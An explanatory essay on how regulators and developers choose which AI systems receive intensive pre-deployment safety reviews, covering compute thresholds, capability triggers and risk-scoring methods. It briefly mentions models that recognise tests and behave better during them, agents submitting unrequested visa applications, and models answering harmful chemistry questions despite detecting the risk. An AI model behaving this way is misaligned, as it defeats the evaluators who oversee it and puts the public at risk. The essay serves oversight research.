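# Deciding Which AI Systems Get an Intensive Safety Review Before Deployment

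## What a pre-deployment review is and why there are too few

A pre-deployment review is a safety examination of an AI system before its release to users. Some reviews last a few days and consist of automated questions with automated marking. Intensive reviews are slower and more expensive, because experts spend weeks on a single system, trying to find out what harm it could do and how well its protections work. Companies release more systems than the available experts can examine at that depth, so someone has to choose which systems get an intensive review. The usual method is to rank systems by outward signs of risk and choose those near the top.

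### What reviewers examine

A model can be dangerous because of what it is able to do or because of what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate tests for each. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to obtain or build weapons, and building further AI systems. A few, such as the ability to tell whether it is being tested or is in real use, matter mainly when the model itself causes the harm. The tests of tendency, called alignment evaluations, check for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied.

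Their rule for combining the two is deliberately pessimistic. They advise treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or its alignment fails. Good behaviour in tests doesn't change this classification, but it is part of the evidence the developer has to produce, along with strong controls against misuse, before releasing the model.

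The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, works from a more practical list. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, says the institute focuses on misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, on systems that act autonomously, and on effects on people and society, including how far a model can change people's beliefs. AISI also tests safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, by trying to get around them.

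The methods differ greatly in the effort they require. Automated question sets need little, because a second language model marks the answers against an expert-written rubric. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model much as a determined user would, though AISI notes that they usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies are the slowest method. They compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. AISI considers these studies impractical for every domain of concern, and warns against drawing strong claims from the automated tests alone.

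A recent agent test illustrates one part of a review, measuring what a model can do under favourable conditions. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with several layers of protection and no planted route for an attacker. The model started on an outside machine without login details and had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI attached many caveats to the result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, better software around the model or a human partner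 could have improved the results further.

### Who carries it out, and what can follow

The first reviewers are the developer's own staff, who know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders who reach it through an interface. Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can substitute for this internal testing, but also want outside researchers to have access and independent auditors to judge whether release is safe. Private firms and governments each do some of this outside work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have grown up around AISI, and count ten other countries with similar institutes.

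The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026, its official name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In principle, a bad result can have large consequences. Shevlane and colleagues write that the developer can hold the model back, release it with tighter guardrails, or start with a small group of users and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates. If the model is still in training, the developer can pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.

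In practice, the consequences are often milder. AISI regards the science as too young for certification, so its reviews produce findings that a developer may act on, not a verdict of "safe". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the US government blocked Mythos and Fable, and its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

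### The same model in two products

A model is the trained system, and a deployment is that model in a particular product, with its users, tools and safeguards. Much public discussion treats the two as the same, which is a mistake when ranking systems for review.

Suppose one company builds a homework helper on GPT-6.2 Astra and another builds an agent that maintains office networks. The homework helper has a text box, keeps the safeguards on and ends each session after a few pages. The network agent has a command line, an administrator's password and permission to work through the night. In Zero Energy, the model's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The network agent already has much of what such a run would require, while the homework helper can't support one, which is a reason to examine the network agent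 first. But if the worry is bad advice or the shaping of beliefs, a homework helper with several million teenage users is the product to examine first.

OpenAI made a similar distinction when the Zero Energy results came out. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (December 2026), the company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter protections against high-risk cyber assistance, and that broader access requires an additional security check. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle how much of AISI's finding applies to the public product. That depends on how well the protections hold against someone trying to break them, which a test with the safeguards off can't measure.

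The model matters as well as the product. Shevlane and colleagues observe that many governance proposals sort AI by field of application, as the draft EU AI Act did with its "high-risk" uses, but that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a field that looks harmless. For example, a student who gets past the homework helper's safeguards can copy an attack program out of the text box and run it at home. Reviewers therefore need to know about both the model and its setting. They also need to look again when the setting changes, because the change can alter the risk of a system they have already reviewed. AISI's examples of such changes are a new tool such as web search, extra training for a special field, and an option for customers to retrain the model themselves.

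### Risk factors, misses and two sources of harm

A risk factor is an observable feature of a system or its use that reviewers take to signal higher risk, such as the amount of computation used in training or access to a command line. A risk score combines several risk factors into one number, which reviewers use to rank systems. A missed case is a system that reviewers ranked low or passed over and that proved seriously harmful. AISI concedes that its early method, which favoured models likely to match or exceed the best existing ones, could miss other systems that pose risk.

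An accidental hazard is harm that nobody intends, such as a medical assistant getting a dose wrong. Its probability doesn't depend on how reviewers divide their time, so the assistant is no more likely to make the error if they spend the month on a different product. Adversarial misuse is harm caused by someone who chooses which system to use and how, and who may take the reviewers' priorities into account. A fraudster who learns that experts spent weeks reviewing one product can try another.

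Misaligned models don't fit this division perfectly. The harm they cause counts as accidental because no person intends it. But a model that can recognise a test and behave better during it weakens the assumption that an accidental hazard is unaffected by the review.

### How few reviews there are

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total includes assessments done after release, so the number of intensive pre-deployment reviews is probably smaller. AISI has evaluated more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025 to 2026 annual report of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That is about one model a month since AISI was founded.

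Releases come faster than intensive reviews. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* lists four launches by two developers in September 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on the 1st, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd. One busy month doesn't establish an annual rate, but three weeks separate the first launch from the other three, and the most thorough of AISI's three tiers of testing can take several weeks for a single system. Google, Microsoft and xAI also have testing agreements with CAISI, so their models add to the queue. Each model may also be used in many products.

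The institutes' budgets are small, especially in the US. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan, and that AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, counts only the regular $10 million a year and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. DSIT says AISI has over 100 technical staff.

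FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year. In July, one bill before the House set the figure at $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. By November the center had also lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an October plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials.

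Computing power is relatively cheap, at least for this kind of test. The median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. But AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a Swiss news report. The institute had expected the test to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on its first use. Once every new model passes a test, reviewers can no longer use it to tell which models are stronger, and writing a harder one takes skilled people away from reviewing. As models improve, reviewers therefore have more tests to replace as well as more models to review.

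### Access to the models

Even a well-staffed institute can review only what developers hand over. AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would require legislation. In the United States, companies also take part in CAISI's evaluations voluntarily, according to NIST. The quality of access matters too. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do without first having to break its protections. An institute that received only the public version would have to spend part of its time breaking them.

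Reviewers can quickly lose access to a developer's models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American bodies had received it. ITPro describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access. AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

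On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

Seventeen days after that report, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By then the three models released on 22 September had been out for almost three weeks. AISI could still examine them, but its findings would come too late to affect the original release.

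Even if AISI had ranked Mythos 5.1 first for risk, it could not have reviewed the model, because it didn't have access to it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls AISI the best-funded government agency of its kind, so a larger budget would not have helped. Narayan said he was very confident of continued access, but The Indian Express also quoted him telling reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

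## How reviewers choose which AI systems to examine

Reviewers have to choose which systems to examine before they know much about them. The developer can tell them how much computation went into training, who will use the product and which tools the model will have. Reviewers may also have results from a few quick tests. They have to guess from this information which systems have serious problems that several weeks of expert work would uncover.

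### Features that signal risk

Governments and companies draw on much the same eight risk factors, though few schemes use all of them. The easiest to obtain is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage. Developers know the approximate figure before training starts, when there is no model to test.

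Measured capability is a more direct sign of potential harm. If a model can break into a simulated company network, it may well be able to break into a real one. But a test result depends on which tasks the testers set and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. AISI found that models' results vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a poor result on one kind is weak evidence of poor ability on the others. It also admits that its methods fall far short of drawing out everything a model could do for a determined user.

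The number of users matters because rare failures happen more often when more people use a system. If one session in a million ends in serious harm, a product with 1,000 sessions a day will cause about one such case every three years, while a product with 50 million will cause about 50 a day. This reasoning works well for harms like bad medical advice, but not for cyberattacks, because a single skilled attacker among a few hundred customers may be enough to cause serious harm.

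When an AI system can use tools and act on its own, there is no person to catch a mistake before it takes effect. The homework helper's user reads an answer before deciding what to do with it, but the network agent's commands run without anyone checking them. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a minor case in which Anthropic's agents, during a test by the company, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The applications seem to have done little harm, but a model without web access couldn't have sent them.

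A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. Review before release is unusually important for these models because the developer can't recall them if reviewers find a problem later.

Some uses are sensitive because mistakes in them do more harm. An error rate of one in a thousand answers is a nuisance in an assistant that recommends films but dangerous in one that recommends drug doses. Credit, hiring, policing and schooling are also sensitive because a wrong answer can change the course of someone's life.

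Strong safeguards lower the risk, but when reviewers are choosing which systems to examine, they mostly have only the developer's description of those safeguards. A recent result suggests they should read it sceptically. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI gave roughly 30 models 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. The models usually answered even when they detected that a question could serve a harmful purpose. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model detects dangerous requests, and a reviewer who knew only that would overestimate the protection.

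Finally, reviewers treat novelty as a warning sign because past experience is a poor guide to a new capability, training method or kind of use. An old model can also become risky even if its developer hasn't changed it. AISI wants to retest models when outsiders publish better software for running them as agents or find a new way around safeguards.

### One condition or a judgement over several

A trigger turns one of these factors into a rule. Any system that meets the condition goes to review, regardless of its other features. The developer can predict the outcome, and two officials with the same information will reach the same decision. The disadvantage is that no other factor counts. For example, the homework helper and the network agent both run on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a trigger based on the model's training compute selects both products or neither.

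Reviewers who weigh a list of factors can distinguish between two systems by their tools and users. However, reviewers may disagree about which factors matter more, and a developer who dislikes the decision has more grounds to dispute it. Canada's federal government reduces reviewers' discretion by converting questionnaire answers into a score. Most other schemes combine a trigger with some room for judgement.

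### Training compute as a first filter

AISI's staff at first chose models for review partly by estimated training compute. They relied on scaling laws, the statistical relationships between training resources and performance, to identify models likely to match the best existing ones. AISI treated compute only as a proxy for capability and planned to develop a better selection method. Each review depended on the developer's cooperation.

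The estimate itself is simple. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

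The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such a model is treated as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to grant one. Otherwise, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does most of this work under the Commission's supervision, and crossing the threshold doesn't send the model to a government laboratory. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses a threshold ten times higher.

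Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Compute can be measured, a developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check the developer's claim against hardware records. Very large training runs are also expensive, so a threshold exempts small companies. A firm that builds a homework helper on another company's model, for example, will never come near 10²⁵ FLOP of its own. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter and to base decisions about protective measures on tests of what the model can do. That seems right to me, because reviewers would only need to run some quick tests on a harmless model above the threshold.

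A dangerous model below the compute threshold is a more serious problem, and it can now arise in several ways. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models outperformed within a year. One of them, Llama 3 8B, took about a fifth of the compute to train, by the formula above. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill without a comparable training run.

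The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built by training V3 further to reason through problems, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was one of the strongest models of its day, but it fell below the threshold unless the extra training tripled the total compute.

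Reasoning models raise a further difficulty, because some of their ability comes from computation at the time of use. A user who pays for a longer run may get a better result from the same trained model. Training compute doesn't include the tokens in a Zero Energy run, or the tools and software that a customer adds later.

A regulator could lower the compute threshold, but many ordinary models would then face review as well. A better approach is to keep high compute as one reason to examine a model, and to give models below the threshold an inexpensive capability test instead of skipping them.

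### The American cyber benchmark

The United States uses a capability test to choose which models to examine. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and other officials.

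A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be much earlier than the public release, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release.

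According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a May draft of the order allowed 90 days, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Thirty days is enough for one intensive review of the kind that takes AISI several weeks, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and test the model again.

The benchmark directly measures the ability that worries the government, so it avoids the main weakness of using compute. A small model can qualify if it hacks well, and huge models don't qualify automatically. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at helping with chemical weapons and still fall outside the order. CAISI can examine such a model under its separate agreements with developers. The trigger also depends on developers coming forward, since officials can't easily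 score an unreleased model they have never received.

The framework now exists, though the public knows little about it. The 60-day period ended on 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the work was finished on time, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports a similar confirmation. On 4 August the administration discussed the process with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

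The review leaves out open-weight models, an exemption that Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* the day after the meeting. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report, suggests that the aim was to keep American companies competitive with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their models' weights. That may be a good commercial reason, but it is a backwards way to choose models for a safety review, because nobody can withdraw an open model after finding a serious problem with it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected for a different reason, saying that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

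Late in August it was still unclear whether the programme was running. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, on its many conversations with developers, but he didn't say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Stronger evidence came in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that at the end of the month Google said it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Neither report mentions a benchmark score or a formal designation, so it is unclear whether officials selected these models using the classified test or the companies offered their best ones.

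Calling the reviews "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies to take part. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in June, before the framework was ready, to give the government a preview of its latest models. The government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that same month, which gives other companies a strong incentive to participate. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's report that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it is quarrelling with.

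The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then its secrecy had led to a lawsuit, which Hale (2026) describes in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and a campaign from both left and right for its publication, which Stan (2026) covers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. Its larger criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, though the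 government would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time, and the process is limited to 30 days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is separate from the framework. Six technology companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September, making voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under dates agreed on 3 December, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a board committee's review of compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates do not change which models the NSA examines. The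 Super Intelligence Force could bring a larger change. Trump set up this group of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology.

### The EU's list for models below the line

The EU backs up its compute trigger with judgement. The Commission can decide that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria for that decision:

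- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used in training, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for instance text, images or biological sequences;
- results on capability tests, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
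- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria describe the scale of the training run, so they tend to miss the small but capable models that the compute threshold also misses. The fifth, which covers test results, is the most useful for catching them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, would stand out for its test results despite the modest scale of its training. The Annex assigns no weights and doesn't say how many criteria a model has to meet, so the Commission can act on test results alone.

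The two criteria about users are much less helpful before release, because a new model has no users yet. Reviewers can apply them at that stage only by forecasting demand or looking at the developer's previous products. The criteria suit products that are already widely used, so in practice this part of the EU's list helps identify models that nobody selected the first time.

The Annex's seven criteria don't include safeguards, openness of weights or sensitivity of use. The Act covers sensitive uses elsewhere, in its list of high-risk applications, but an official who follows the Annex closely has no explicit reason to treat a model with published weights differently from one that the developer can switch off. If the Commission designates a model, its developer has the same duties as the developer of a model above the compute threshold, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

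### What sets off a full evaluation at the developers

Large developers have their own rules for deciding when a model needs a full evaluation. These rules are voluntary, but they still matter because a developer's staff see a model months before any government does.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its versions from October 2024 and 2025, required a comprehensive assessment if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had assessed. The two measurable triggers were a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, and six months' accumulated progress in fine-tuning a model and drawing out its abilities. The adjustment addresses part of the objection to using raw compute, since a more efficient method raises the figure even if the developer buys no more hardware. The six-month rule covers improvements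 made after the main training run. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) relies more on judgement. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the company's danger thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. Examples include new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what the company's systems can do, and smaller models that turn out unexpectedly strong. They also include old models under new conditions, for instance when OpenAI lets customers retrain them or publishes their weights. Agents that only OpenAI's staff use can count as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

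The safeguards depend on the level the model reaches. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, which led to stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is organised around "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The first version, from May 2024, set the aim of running a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 version places more emphasis on changes in the model, with a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance. Early-warning tests are supposed to alert staff before a model reaches a critical level, so they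 have time to prepare.

Rules like OpenAI's are better suited to deployments than a fixed compute threshold, because a new tool or user group can trigger a new evaluation of an unchanged model. Their weakness is that the company that wants to ship an update also decides whether it has a "plausible chance" of being dangerous, and outsiders never hear about most of the cases in which the company decides it doesn't. A numerical threshold, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute, leaves less room for wishful thinking, but the company still does the measuring.

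### Reviewing products at Microsoft and Meta

Large technology companies also have to choose which of their many products to review, most of which use models that somebody has already evaluated. Microsoft sorts its products by how sensitive their uses are. Its staff must report a planned system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

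Any one of these is enough to open a case. Specialists then look at the product's purpose, likely users and planned protections, and decide what advice or requirements to give the product team. They can bring in senior colleagues on difficult cases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. The 2025 edition reported that roughly three-quarters of 2024 cases concerned generative AI.

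Three hundred submissions a year is about six a week. Few can have received an examination that takes experts weeks, so the programme probably serves mainly to sort cases and attach conditions. Its strength is that it looks at the product, so the homework helper could qualify because of its effect on vulnerable teenagers even if its underlying model had passed every cyber test. But the process relies on a product team first recognising that its own idea is sensitive, which is a weakness.

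Meta has gone further by automating much of the sorting. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Human reviewers previously examined new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision, with a list of risks the AI has identified and requirements to meet before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements.

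Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complicated issues. This is a reasonable aim, because specialists who spend their week approving changes to the colour of a button have less time to review a feature that lets strangers contact children. But in documents that NPR saw, Meta also discussed automating reviews in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to describe as low-risk.

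One former executive objected that there would be more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm before anyone noticed a problem. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that their employer judges them on other things. In his experience, earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking that missed significant risks.

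The problem Krieger raises is more serious, because better software wouldn't solve it. An engineer might add a feature that shares users' locations with their friends without considering that a violent former partner could use it. The questionnaire would then omit that risk, the software wouldn't flag the feature, and the specialist who might have asked about the risk would never review it.

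## Turning risk factors into a score

Reviewers who know the facts about each system still have to decide which to examine first. One system may be very capable but have few users, while another is weaker but open to everyone. To compare such systems consistently, reviewers need a rule for combining these factors into a risk score.

The risk score is a substitute for expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up over all the outcomes. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, write it as

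R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the size of the harm and p(ω) is its probability. Before release, nobody knows most of these probabilities. Reviewers therefore score the features they can observe, in the hope that systems with higher scores also have higher expected harm.

### Adding and multiplying

The most common kind of risk score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

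Each xᵢ is the system's score on one risk factor, for example from 0 to 5, and wᵢ is that factor's weight. The weights add up to 1, so S is also between 0 and 5.

In a weighted sum, an extra point on one factor raises the total by the same amount whatever the other scores are. A high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Adding scores is reasonable for factors that cause harm separately, but less so for capability and weak safeguards, because weak safeguards matter a great deal only if the model can do something dangerous.

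The alternative is to multiply:

P = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

When the scores are multiplied, the effect of each factor depends on the others. Doubling a system's reach score doubles its product, which is correct if the score is proportional to the number of users and each user adds the same chance of harm. Ordinary weights don't change how systems rank, because they multiply every system's product by the same amount. Reviewers who want capability to count for more have to raise its score to a higher power.

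When factors are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes the score zero. That makes sense if zero means the factor is absent, since a system with no users can't harm any. But on many forms, 0 is just the lowest category. If reviewers give 0 for "safeguards as strong as any we have seen", a system that scores 5 on everything else goes to the bottom of the list, even though the best safeguards sometimes fail.

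Whether to add or multiply the scores also depends on what one point stands for, so reviewers have to decide that first. Suppose a reach score of 3 means 1,000 users, 4 means 10,000 and 5 means 100,000, and the other scales also go up by a factor of ten at each step. The scores are then logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and multiplying the scores would make no sense.

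Banerjee and Raju also treat a system's risk as a sum of parts from its data, its hardware and its models. They say that they aren't claiming the parts are independent, and that any interaction between them ends up in one part or another. People who add up risk factors usually make the same simplification without mentioning it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has four systems waiting for an intensive review but time to review only one. The systems are a coding agent for its own engineers, a model whose weights it plans to publish, an update to its public chatbot, and a hospital assistant that suggests drug doses. The company's reviewers score each system from 0 to 5 on four risk factors. A high score for safeguards means they are weak.

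| System | Capability | Reach | Autonomy | Weakness of safeguards | Sum, capability weighted 0.4 and the rest 0.2 | Sum, equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agent | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 75 |
| Open-weight model | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.75 | 180 |
| Chatbot update | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.75 | 30 |
| Hospital assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.25 | 24 |

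The same facts about the two systems can produce different rankings. If capability has twice the weight of each other factor, the coding agent gets the review. With equal weights, the open-weight model scores higher, and if the reviewers multiply the factor scores, its total is more than twice the coding agent's.

A small change in the weights can reverse the order. If capability has weight w and the other three factors share the rest equally, the agent scores 3 + 2w and the open-weight model scores 4 − w. The scores are equal when w is one-third. A committee that considers capability "somewhat more important" than the other factors could reasonably choose 0.3, which would send the open-weight model to review, or 0.4, which would send the agent.

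The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores. If one reviewer gives the agent 4 for capability instead of 5, its weighted score falls to 3.4 and it loses its lead.

The hospital assistant comes last every time because none of the four factors measures how severe an error would be, and a wrong dose can kill a patient. If the reviewers add severity as a fifth factor and give the assistant 5 and the chatbot 2, the assistant scores 2.8 to the chatbot's 2.6 with equal weights, and 120 to 60 by product. No weighting of the original four factors would put the assistant first, because the open-weight model scores higher on all of them. A large enough weight on autonomy or safeguards would lift the assistant above the chatbot, but it would also raise the score of every other autonomous or poorly protected system, even if its errors were harmless.

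### Why simple weights often do well

A well-known result in psychology suggests that weights often matter little, even though they look decisive in the example. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) compared expert judgement with several kinds of weighted sum. A "proper" model uses weights fitted statistically to past outcomes, while an "improper" model uses weights from another source, such as a guess, or gives every factor the same weight.

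In one of the studies Dawes reviewed, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten pieces of information, including test scores and ratings by other students. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A sum of the ten pieces of information with equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted to a small sample of students reached only 0.57 on other students, because they partly reflected chance patterns in that sample. The judges knew which facts mattered, but they were bad at combining them consistently.

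Dawes also discussed an experiment in which people learned the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade. The experimenters had calculated each value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the results, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. A plain sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with the true values. Adding factors can therefore be a good approximation even when they interact, if each one consistently raises or consistently lowers the result.

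Reviewers of AI systems have good reason to use simple scores. They know of too few seriously harmful systems to fit weights to outcomes, so elaborate weights would mostly reflect the opinion of whoever chose them. Equal weights are also easier to explain and harder to manipulate.

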